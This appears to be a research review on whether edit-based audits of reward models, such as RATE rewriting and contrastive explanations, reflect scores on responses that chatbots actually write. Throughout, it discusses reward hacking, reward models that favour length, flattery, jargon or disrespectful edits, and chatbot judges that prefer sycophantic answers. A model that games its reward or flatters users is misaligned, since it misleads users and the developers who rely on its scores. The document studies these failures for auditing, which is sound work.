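# Do perturbation-based audits of reward models measure behaviour on realistic inputs?

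## Reward models and how edited responses are used to audit them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human preference, with higher scores meant to indicate better responses. Chatbot developers use reward models because people cannot rank every answer a language model writes during training. Developers fit the reward model to a limited number of human judgements, then use its scores to train the language model. Errors in the scores can then affect how the chatbot behaves. For example, if a reward model gives extra credit for length or flattery, training against it tends to produce a wordy or flattering chatbot. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was meant to track does not.

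Auditors often look for such mistakes by changing one thing in a response and measuring how the score changes. But the edited text may be unlike anything the chatbot would write, and it is unclear how well scores on such text predict the scores of responses the chatbot does write.

### From preference pairs to scores

The standard recipe rests on a statistical model of pairwise choice that bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that also circulates online as the RLHF Book, sets it out. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and many such choices make up a preference dataset. The developer then takes a language model and attaches a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The probability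 that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the person picks the first response. Training lowers a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the person picked the first response and 1.70 if they picked the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order.

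Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.82, so a score has no meaning on its own and auditors work with differences. If two responses had equal scores, an edit that raised one by half a point would raise its probability of being preferred from 50% to 62%. Training also optimises scores only on pairs in the dataset, so the score for a kind of text missing from that dataset depends on how the network happens to generalise.

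Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy (the language model whose responses get scored) writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely; the cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the objective in its usual form:

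$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, KL measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The term $y\sim\pi_\theta$ matters for auditing because it means the average is taken over responses that the policy generates. Best-of-N also scores only responses that the policy generates, so in both uses the reward model's errors on text that the policy never produces do not affect the result.

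### The forms in use in 2026

*RRC* (August 2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative models, also called scalar models, which output a single number, and generative models, which write out a judgement in words. Generative models still need auditing because their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. *RubricBench* (2026) describes them as prone to inventing critiques that justify a biased verdict.

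Interest has also grown in rubric-based reward models, above all for tasks that lack a single correct answer, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which dates from October. A rubric is a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and a second model check a response against them. In the version that is easiest to follow, the score is the weighted share of criteria met,

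$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. With one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3), a response that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. The team also tried handing the whole list to the judging model and asking for one overall rating, which worked somewhat better.

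*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classes rubric-based reward models as generative and compares scalar models, generative models without rubrics, and rubric-based models on three benchmarks. The best scalar model averaged 81.4% accuracy, the best generative model without a rubric 85.2%, and the paper's own rubric-based model 88.3%. A scalar model still came first on the oldest benchmark, RewardBench, with 95.1%. The RLHF Book's remark that generative models tend to score lower than the others on such tests therefore looks out of date as a general rule.

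The effect an edit can have depends on the form of the reward. Adding a compliment to a response can change a scalar score by any amount, but it changes a score from a checklist of yes-or-no criteria only if it changes the result for at least one criterion.

### Editing a response and scoring it again

In a perturbation audit, the auditor takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, makes an edited response $y'$ that differs in one attribute, and averages the change in score, $r(x,y') - r(x,y)$, over many prompts. If adding flattery without changing the content raises the average score, the auditor concludes that the reward model rewards flattery.

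Editing responses lets an auditor control what changes. Among ordinary responses, the unedited ones a policy produces when people send it prompts, longer responses are often also more thorough, so a correlation between length and score is weak evidence that the reward model favours length itself. An auditor can instead lengthen an answer already known to be correct and compare the scores. This requires access to the scores but no new human labels.

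Auditors edit text in different ways. The crudest is rule-based noise, where a script swaps letters or doubles spaces, for example changing "receive" to "recieve". Such edits should barely change a sound reward model's score. The RLHF Book lists ReWordBench, a benchmark for typos, among the specialised tests of reward models.

One kind of edit adds a phrase to a response without changing the original wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five scalar reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average.

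Auditors use language-model rewrites to vary attributes that no stock phrase can capture. The same team asked a small Llama model to pad correct solutions to school maths problems, which raised their average length from 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones did the opposite and could rank a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies rewrites to broader attributes such as sentiment and complexity, and rewrites each response twice to cancel out artefacts of the rewriting.

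Searched or adversarial text comes from an algorithm that looks for a high score by replacing a word, keeping the replacement if the score went up, and repeating this a few thousand times. The result may be a sensible opening sentence followed by gibberish. Single tokens, the words and word fragments from which language models build text, are the furthest from normal use. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) score each token as if it were a complete reply.

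### A complete audit: contrastive explanations

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), for example, audit reward models by rewriting responses in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They start with two responses that the model has already scored, the higher-scoring "chosen" response and the "rejected" one, and look for edits that reverse the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The chosen response advises revising bonding types and practising with a friend, while the rejected one vaguely suggests reading a book. Making the chosen response less helpful ("revise some things") lowers its score, but not below that of the rejected response. Making it less harmless, by advising the student to copy from a friend, lowers its score below that of the rejected response. Jiang and colleagues call the edit that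 flips the ranking a counterfactual and the edit that leaves it unchanged a semifactual. Other authors use "counterfactual pair" more widely, for any two responses to the same prompt that are meant to differ only in the attribute under test, whether or not the ranking flips.

GPT-4o makes the edits in two steps. It first identifies the words in a response that bear on one attribute, such as assertiveness, correctness or verbosity. It then rewrites the response around those words, making a chosen response worse or a rejected response better. With 15 attributes, each comparison yields 30 edited responses. Jiang and colleagues wanted edits that were grammatical, close to the original and varied, and they ruled out random swaps of characters or words because the results would not be interpretable sentences. They did not list probability under a policy as a criterion, so an edit can meet their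 criteria and still be something no chatbot would send.

The test used 150 comparisons from each of three public preference datasets and three small open reward models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. The baselines were Polyjuice, an older text-editing model built on GPT-2, and GPT-4o prompted to make random changes without being given any attributes. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method found at least one flip.

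| Dataset | Source of edits | Flip by worsening the chosen response | Flip by improving the rejected response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% | 26% |
| | Random rewrites | 64% | 38% | 22% |
| | Attribute by attribute | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| Helpfulness | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% | 13% |
| | Random rewrites | 84% | 23% | 21% |
| | Attribute by attribute | 81% | 98% | 80% |
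| HelpSteer2 | Random rewrites | 86% | 5% | 4% |
| | Attribute by attribute | 83% | 39% | 33% |

Almost any damage will lower a good response's score, but improving a poor response takes a targeted edit. This is why untargeted edits do well in the third column and badly in the fourth. The attribute method also stayed closer in meaning to the originals than random rewriting did. On the harmlessness data, the average semantic distance, which compares numerical encodings of the two texts, was 0.36 against 0.70. However, this is the distance from one particular response, not a measure of how likely a policy would be to write the edited version.

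To describe each reward model's overall behaviour, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons per dataset, kept those on which all three models agreed, and counted how often editing each attribute flipped the ranking. One of the three models was trained on the harmlessness data. On that dataset, its ranking flipped most often when edits touched harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality or the avoidance of an answer, and its pattern of flips looked different from those of the other two. This is a fair check on the method because the audit recovered a known difference between the models.

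It also found some odd results. One prompt in the harmlessness data was about betting on dog fights, and the chosen response avoided the question. When GPT-4o made that response disrespectful to the user, or added false information, the same reward model gave it a higher score. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also gave higher scores to disrespectful edits. These results do not necessarily mean that training will produce a rude assistant. A refusal that insults the user is easy to write on request, but a polite assistant may hardly ever produce one by itself, and training can only reinforce responses that the assistant produces.

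### Probable and improbable text

That worry is about distributions, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A policy supplies a distribution for every prompt. It gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A text is off-distribution when it has little or no probability under a stated distribution. The distribution has to be stated because a reply full of typos, for example, is off-distribution for most chatbots but normal for a teenager texting. The raw probability is not much of a guide, because every long response is improbable (200 tokens with a probability of one half each multiply out to about $10^{-60}$). It is more useful to compare the response with what the policy typically writes for the same prompt.

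The audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses on which an auditor measures the reward model, together with how often each kind occurs. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o's rewrites of responses from public datasets. The policy-induced distribution comes from a given policy answering prompts, so it shifts as the policy changes throughout reinforcement learning. The procedure of a perturbation audit does not ensure that the two distributions match.

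The case against reading such audits at face value can now be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Edited responses are improbable in use: the policies whose output the reward model scores would seldom or never write them.
2. Scores on improbable inputs need not match scores on probable ones.
3. Auditors and their readers take audit results as statements about use.

If all three hold, an audit may report a bias that has no effect in selection or training, or miss one that does.

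Two studies treat results on edited responses as evidence about a model's broader behaviour. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made controlled edits that worsened them, and counted how often a judging model ranked the approved answer higher. They present the result as alignment with human preferences. Fein and colleagues introduce their hedged and padded answers as evidence about reward hacking in training, but they caution that a correction for length can succeed on the test that motivated it and still fail to carry over to best-of-N sampling.

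The probability of an edited response has to be measured, and it surely differs between a hedge, which chatbots often write, and a lone token. It also depends on the policy. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more common, so an insulting refusal that the reference policy almost never writes could become frequent during training if it appears at least occasionally and the reward model scores it highly. Under the second premise, audit findings need not hold in use. Some may still hold, but the auditor has to show that they do.

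## What a pair of edited responses measures

An auditor who wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers could start with answers that already exist: average the scores of the long ones and subtract the average score of the short ones. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimator. Let $W=1$ for a response that has the attribute and $W=0$ for one that lacks it. The naive estimator then approaches

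$$\tau_{\text{naive}} = m_1 - m_0$$

as the dataset grows. Here $m_w = \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y)\mid W=w]$ is the average score of responses with $W=w$, for a prompt $X$ and a response $Y$ drawn from the dataset.

This gap includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the attribute. For example, longer responses tend to be more thorough. Collecting more responses does not remove these effects.

The alternative is to ask how the score would change if the attribute changed and nothing else did. Write $Y(1)$ for a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ for the same response without it. The average treatment effect is

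$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))].$$

The statistical reason for editing responses is that a dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so the auditor has to produce the other.

Two narrower averages answer slightly different questions:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]$$
$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]$$

An auditor estimates the effect on the treated (ATT) by removing the attribute from responses that had it, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) by adding it to responses that lacked it. The two effects can differ a good deal. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that a leading open reward model gave responses higher scores for using lists on how-to questions but not on a broad mix of prompts. If a chatbot writes lists mainly for how-to questions, the ATT for lists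 will probably be well above the ATU.

The naive gap equals the ATT plus a term for how the two groups of responses would have differed anyway:

$$\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{ATT} + \big(\mathbb{E}[r(X,Y(0))\mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[r(X,Y(0))\mid W=0]\big)$$

For example, suppose extra length adds 0.1 to the score of the long answers, and after trimming they would still score 0.8 higher than the short ones because they are more accurate. The naive gap is then 0.9, of which 0.8 comes from accuracy.

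### What the rest of the text has to look like

The phrase "changing only the attribute" doesn't specify what the rest of the response says. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes an attribute's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. To define an isolated effect, the analyst has to choose a distribution for the rest of the text, such as the one in the whole corpus or the one among texts that have the attribute, and use it for both versions being compared. This choice can change the measured effect, even for the same reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about regression-style measures, which depend jointly on the reward model, the chosen features and the audit distribution.

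Isolating an attribute's effect also requires overlap, which means that the attribute must sometimes be present and sometimes absent for each kind of surrounding text. Ordinary responses often fail this requirement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. A dataset with almost none of them provides little evidence about the effect of succinctness in complete answers. An editor can write the missing combination, but the rarer it is, the more the auditor depends on edits to observe it and the less often the reward model will receive it in use.

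### Rewriting twice

RATE, the procedure that Reber and colleagues propose, deals with a more immediate problem, which is that editors make changes nobody requested. To edit sentiment, they instruct GPT-4o to adjust the response to the requested sentiment and "change *nothing* else", but it also corrects typos and tidies formatting. If the auditor compares the original with the rewrite, the measured effect includes the effect of these corrections.

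Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For a response that originally has the attribute, the procedure is as follows.

1. Rewrite the response to remove the attribute, giving $y' = \text{Re}(y,0)$.
2. Rewrite the result to put the attribute back, giving $y'' = \text{Re}(y',1)$.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract: $r(x,y'') - r(x,y')$.

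For a response that starts without the attribute, the editor adds it and then removes it, and the auditor again subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it. In both cases, the comparison doesn't use the original response's score. Averaging the differences over responses that originally had the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging them over the others estimates the ATU. Weighting these two averages by each group's share of the dataset and adding them estimates the ATE. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the team about $60.

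To show why the second rewrite matters, the paper tests an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos are added to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. One of these begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". In the first rewrite, GPT-4o changes the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which starts with a consonant, and also corrects the spelling. The second rewrite restores "It was" and keeps the correct spelling. The table gives the published scores for this review and for one that starts with a consonant and has no added typos. The last two columns always give the score with an opening vowel minus the score without one.

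| Original review | Original's score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect using one rewrite | Effect using two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vowel, typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Opening consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For these two reviews alone, the naive estimate would be −7.6 − (−5.2), or −2.4. Comparing originals with single rewrites gives an average of −1.0, and comparing the two rewrites gives −0.05, close to the correct answer of zero.

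In the second review, GPT-4o also changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to begin with a vowel, then kept the "ex-" when it reversed the edit, writing "My ex-girlfriend". This doesn't harm the comparison between the two rewrites, because both contain the added "ex-", but neither differs from the original only in the attribute being tested.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never alters (such as topic), and features $\xi$ that it may alter (such as grammar).

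They first assume that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o can leave some typos unfixed, as long as it is just as likely to fix a typo when it makes a review negative as when it makes a review positive.

They also assume additivity, which means that the score splits into two parts:

$$r(X,Y(W,Z,\xi)) = f(X,W,Z) + g(X,\xi)$$

With both assumptions in place the proof is short. Let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be the features left by the first and second rewrites. For a response that had the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

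$$f(X,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[g(X,\xi'')] - f(X,0,Z) - \mathbb{E}[g(X,\xi')].$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, the two $g$ terms cancel, leaving $f(X,1,Z)-f(X,0,Z)$, which is also the effect of the attribute in the original response. If scores are bounded and the prompts and responses are independent draws, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and do not argue that language models generally satisfy them.

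The assumption about direction is clearly doubtful for some attributes. Lengthening an answer requires adding something, often new claims, while shortening it requires choosing what to drop. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on the effect of rewriting itself, from a study of AI reviewers for scientific papers. Two language models rewrote 120 conference submissions in opposite directions along six rhetorical dimensions. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised its overall assessment by 0.19 points on average, but folding them into the narrative also raised it, by 0.05. Someone who tested only the more prominent version would attribute the full 0.19 to prominence.

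The choice of editor also mattered. Under the standard review instructions, placing more emphasis on favourable evidence raised the assessment by 0.32 with Opus 4.8 as the editor and by 0.08 with GPT-5.5. A second rewrite can remove changes that an editor makes in both directions, but not differences in how two editors interpret the instruction. Wang and colleagues, who also compare two machine rewrites of each response, use editors from three companies for this reason, and they concede that the effects of correlated changes are hard to separate.

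### When additivity fails

Additivity fails if the effect of the attribute depends on something that rewriting alters. Suppose $\xi=1$ for polished prose and $\xi=0$ for rough prose, and the score is

$$r = a + bW + c\,\xi + d\,W\xi.$$

The attribute is worth $b$ in rough prose and $b+d$ in polished prose. Its average effect on ordinary responses is $b + d\,\mathbb{E}[\xi]$, with $\mathbb{E}[\xi]$ the share of them that are polished. RATE compares rewrites with rewrites, so it estimates $b + d\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{Re}}[\xi]$, where the share is the one found among rewrites. Its error is

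$$d\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{Re}}[\xi] - \mathbb{E}[\xi]\big).$$

Suppose flattery adds 0.2 to the score of a rough response and 1.0 to the score of a polished one. Suppose also that 40% of ordinary responses are polished, but all rewritten ones are. The true average effect is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, but RATE gives 1.0. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the estimate of 1.0 without bringing it closer to 0.52. If flattery helped rough responses and hurt polished ones, the estimate could have the wrong sign.

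The assumption allows other interactions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of the prompt rarely have a purely additive effect, since the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing. RATE can handle this because it rewrites the response and leaves the prompt unchanged. Its result is an average over the prompts the auditor chose.

The size of the error depends on how much rewriting changes the text. Many of the originals that Reber and colleagues used came from people writing casually online, so GPT-4o changed them a lot. A chatbot's replies are probably polished already, so rewriting might change them less. The rewrites of casual human text may even resemble chatbot output more than the originals did, in which case RATE would accidentally bring the audit closer to the conditions of actual use, but Reber and colleagues did not measure this.

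### Tests where the answer is known

In the full version of the vowel test, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words and scored the reviews with an open reward model, FsfairX. The naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as that share rose. The RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout.

They then replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a small model that labels text as positive or negative, and measured the effect of length on its output. A good classifier's output should not depend on how long a review is. They selected film reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation closely. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as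 the correlation grew, and RATE's did not.

The team also measured an effect that should not be zero, the effect of helpfulness on scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. They used 5,148 responses with human ratings and varied the sample so that helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex as well. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate rose. Both rewriting estimates stayed almost constant, and RATE's varied less. The true effect is unknown, so the test can show whether the estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate.

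These are good tests of whether RATE resists correlations in the dataset. However, typos suit the method unusually well, because GPT-4o corrects them when rewriting in either direction and they should not change the effect of an opening vowel. The tests provide much less evidence about attributes such as flattery, whose effect may well depend on the tone of the surrounding text.

### Why length bias shrinks

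Reber and colleagues tested several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench at the time. They found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness with RATE than with the naive estimator, but a larger effect of sentiment. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, OffsetBias, was meant to correct biases in FsfairX, including a bias towards length. Measured with RATE, its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

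The paper's appendix includes four short answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, that GPT-4o first lengthened and then shortened again. On average, ArmoRM scored the lengthened versions 0.029 higher than the originals, but only 0.004 higher than the shortened rewrites. One of the originals starts in lower case and rambles about old shooting games, while both of its rewrites are in tidy prose. Four examples are weak evidence, but most of the apparent effect of length here seems to come from GPT-4o's tidier writing.

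Developers may still need to worry about length even if it has no effect of its own on the reward. Suppose a policy's longer answers are usually more thorough and the reward model scores thorough answers higher. Best-of-N will then select longer answers. The naive gap reflects that tendency better than RATE, which is the better guide to whether length itself raises the score. RATE's result also depends on whether the editor lengthens an answer with useful detail or filler. Reber and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how an effect measured by RATE translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on the reward.

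### Both texts are rewrites

A single-rewrite audit compares one text from the dataset with one from the editor, while RATE compares two texts from the editor. If its assumptions hold, RATE removes the bias caused by the editor's tidying, but it gives no evidence that a policy would write either text.

In one dataset, for example, a chatbot's reply recommends bouillabaisse as an example of a seafood soup and is labelled as lacking positive sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote the reply to be more positive, then rewrote that version to be negative again. The second rewrite describes bouillabaisse as "a disappointing example of a seafood soup". ArmoRM gave the original 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the negative rewrite 0.051. The measured effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.002 when the positive rewrite is compared with the original, and 0.052 when it is compared with the negative rewrite.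 Nearly all of the larger effect comes from the low score of a sentence that a helpful chatbot would have little reason to write.

One rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one asking whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues treat such cases as a sign that the attribute is poorly defined for the text, and they look for them by reading samples. They acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective because there is no correct version to compare it with. Reading samples can catch absurd sentences, but it is much less likely to catch a fluent reply that a particular policy hardly ever gives. Finding those replies requires measuring how often the policy writes them.

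### An audit with human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied RATE to five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each attribute. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For sycophancy, the team generated opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used mostly human-written questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote that version to weaken the attribute again. The two rewrites formed the pair.

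Three crowd workers voted on each pair for four of the attributes, and three of the paper's authors voted on each pair for vagueness because the questions needed expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two figures for four open reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model ranked the strengthened version higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differed from the human majority.

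The reward models ranked the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, the largest skew the paper reports. But people chose it about as often, and miscalibration for structure was only 12.6%. The reward models ranked the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, close to an even split, but people chose it in only 20.9%, and miscalibration exceeded 50%. If the models and people had picked the jargon version at these rates but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices were therefore almost no help in predicting which version people would choose in a given jargon pair.

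The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than 50%. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but the chatbot judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

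Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the amount of each attribute and the choice between the two responses. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for human choices, so on average the reward model favoured these attributes and people mildly disliked them. They describe the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, and the difference in sign matters more.

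Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty among the voters. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it cannot go below 67%. Agreement was 71.9% for length, which implies that only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote. Even a very good reward model would often differ from such narrow majorities. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, so the miscalibration found there is harder to attribute to noise.

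For vagueness, the editor, GPT-4o, first had to touch briefly on a wider range of topics, then go deeper into one of them while keeping the length roughly the same. The two versions therefore differ in what they cover as well as in how specific they are. For structure, the printed instruction for undoing the change is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. This may be a slip in the appendix, but if the team used that instruction, the supposedly plain versions may have kept their lists.

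### What human votes can correct

The votes address a serious weakness of audits that look only at scores. If a rewrite makes a response worse, for instance by burying the answer in technical terms, a sound reward model should lower its score, and people reading the same pair should also prefer the other version. If a rewrite improves a response, both should favour the rewrite. Comparing the model with people on identical pairs therefore controls for quality, including any changes the editor introduced by mistake.

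A human majority vote does not control for realism, because voters are asked which of two responses is better but not whether a chatbot would write either of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate jargon with a reply about exercise that mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". A human majority can establish that a reward model is wrong to prefer this reply to a plain one. Whether the mistake affects a chatbot's training depends on how often the policy answers questions about exercise in that style.

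People also seem to judge edited pairs differently from ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the edited pairs. When only one had a list-like structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for the edited pairs. The team suggests that an attribute stands out more when an edit isolates it. Another likely reason is that jargon in an ordinary response often comes with real expertise, while the editor added it to an answer that did not need it. The queries and voters also differed, so the comparison is loose, but the drop from 54% to 21% is large.

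The same issue affects the remedy Bharadwaj and colleagues tried. They had GPT-4o add an attribute to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the gain came from jargon and vagueness, and miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits, so part of the gain may come from the reward models learning to recognise GPT-4o's version of jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that their synthetic edits may not cover the ways these attributes appear in natural phrasing.

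An auditor could try to correct for the mismatch statistically, or could sample a policy until it produces responses both with and without the attribute. Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects by reweighting the texts they have to match a target distribution. *Text-Transport* (2023) transfers estimated effects from one collection of texts to another, and states that this requires any text that could occur in the target to have some chance of occurring in the source. For an audit, the source is the set of edited responses and the target is what the policy writes. If the policy flatters people in ways the editor never does, reweighting the edited responses cannot show how the reward model scores that flattery. Edited responses that the policy would never write get a weight of zero, so an audit consisting mostly of such responses would leave little data for the estimate.

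## What counts as a realistic response

An auditor who wants to reweight edited responses to match "what the policy writes" has to specify which policy and which prompts. The word "realistic" leaves this choice unclear because it could reasonably describe at least four different distributions.

Lamparth and colleagues supply a notation for them. Let $\mathcal{D}(x)$ be the distribution of prompts and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that a policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The policy-induced distribution is then

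$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y\mid x),$$

and $\mu_{\text{aud}}(x,y)$ is the audit distribution. Both are distributions over prompts and responses together, so a response is probable only as an answer to something.

| Distribution | Prompts | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data, $q$ | Those in the preference dataset | Whichever models or people supplied the dataset |
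| Reference policy, $\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ | The developer's training prompts | The policy before training against the reward |
| Optimised policy, $\mu_{\pi^\star}$ | The developer's training prompts | The policy after that training |
| Real use, $\mu_{\text{use}}$ | Those that users send | The policy that answers them |

The preference data is an attractive source of responses because the reward model was trained on it, but it is a bad place to look for some biases. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to remove biases by reweighting the training pairs, attributes a reward model's reliance on length and formatting jointly to the data and the learning process, because those cues do predict which response won in the data. A reward model that relies on length will therefore look accurate on more data of the same kind.

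Best-of-N sampling draws its candidates from the reference policy, and reinforcement learning starts from it. Lamparth and colleagues call this policy a natural choice of audit distribution, but note that reward-model benchmarks usually use a different one.

Optimisation then moves the policy. For the training objective with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

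Suppose that one reply in a thousand opens with flattery, that these replies score 2 points higher than all the others, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of a flattering opening rise by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, so one reply in 19 now opens with flattery. The resulting distribution of replies depends on the reward model under audit, and nobody can sample from it before training.

Real use differs from the others in its prompts. Wang and colleagues generated synthetic prompts on 20 topics because they found it hard to extract coherent, non-toxic topics from WildChat and LMArena, two public collections of real conversations. That is reasonable, but synthetic prompts don't show how often each topic comes up in real use. For example, they found a preference for lists only on how-to questions, so it matters in proportion to how often users ask such questions.

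### Weighting an effect by a population

Survey researchers ran into this problem with conjoint experiments. In a typical one, respondents choose between two profiles, of political candidates for instance, and the researcher draws each profile's attributes at random from a distribution fixed beforehand, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes. The measured effect of one attribute is an average over all the others. Writing $\tau_g$ for the effect among profiles of type $g$ and $P(g)$ for the share of such profiles,

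$$\tau(P) = \sum_g P(g)\,\tau_g.$$

Researchers usually make every profile equally likely. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that 88% of the 2014–2018 political science articles they reviewed did so. They instead propose a population-weighted effect, in which $P(g)$ is each profile's frequency in a target population that the researcher names.

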